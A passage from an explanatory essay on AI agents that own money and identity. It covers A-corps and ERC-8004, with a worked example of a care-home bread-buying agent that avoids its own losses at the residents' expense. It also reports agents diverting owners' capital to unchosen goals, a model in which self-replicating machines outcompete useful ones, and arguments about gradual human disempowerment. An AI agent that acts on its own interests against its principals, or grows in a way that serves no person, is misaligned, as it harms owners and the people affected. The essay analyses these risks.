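The simulations use invented numbers, not data from real agent markets, but the conditions they model already exist. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a public identity and a feedback record but doesn't necessarily link the agent to a real person. Under the A-corp proposal, customers could trace an agent's new name to its human owners, so the owners would find it harder to start again after a fraud.

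### Whose mistakes the agent would correct

An agent that has money, a lasting identity and a strong dislike of losses will try to avoid its own losses, which may not be what its principal wants. Suppose the agent that buys bread for the care home forfeits 500 if the residents complain and earns a bonus of 10 if a change of bakery succeeds. A new bakery has a 90% chance of making the residents 200 better off, and a 10% chance of making them 100 worse off and causing complaints. Switching would gain the residents 170 on average, but the agent would expect to gain 9 in bonuses and lose 50 in forfeits. It therefore stays with the old bakery, which is the correct choice by its own measure.

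The owner could adjust the bonus and the forfeit, but she would need to know the agent's goals to get them right. In their A-corp proposal, Arbel and colleagues accept that those goals may differ from what people want. They expect the agents in charge to employ others with different goals, and to pay them by letting them spend some of the A-corp's resources however they like. Some of the human owners' capital could therefore go to purposes they never chose.

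Selection might make this worse, because an A-corp survives by keeping its money and computing power, whether or not it serves anyone well. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If nobody can perfectly distinguish ordinary machines from a variant that multiplies faster, the variant takes over. Eventually the machines make only more machines, and people consume nothing. This is an extreme result from a simple model, but it shows how competition could reward agents for growth that benefits no person. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies stay responsive to people because they depend on human work and spending. Agents that owned capital and traded with one another would depend less on both.

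Proponents reply that agents already have goals that differ from their owners'. If so, shielding agents from losses won't make them loyal, and it leaves the law with less influence over them. Damages also depend on the victim's loss rather than the agent's aims, so an agent that wants to keep its money has to take a pedestrian's safety into account even if it cares nothing for her. Salib and Goldstein add that an agent that gets its income from trade has to offer people something they will pay for.

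This works well when someone suffers a harm that a court recognises and can show which agent caused it. But a court is unlikely to award damages for many of the mistakes in the trials with delegated agents, such as buying an unwanted second snowboard or selling a bike too cheaply. An agent could pay every legal debt and keep making bad deals for its owner without losing anything itself.
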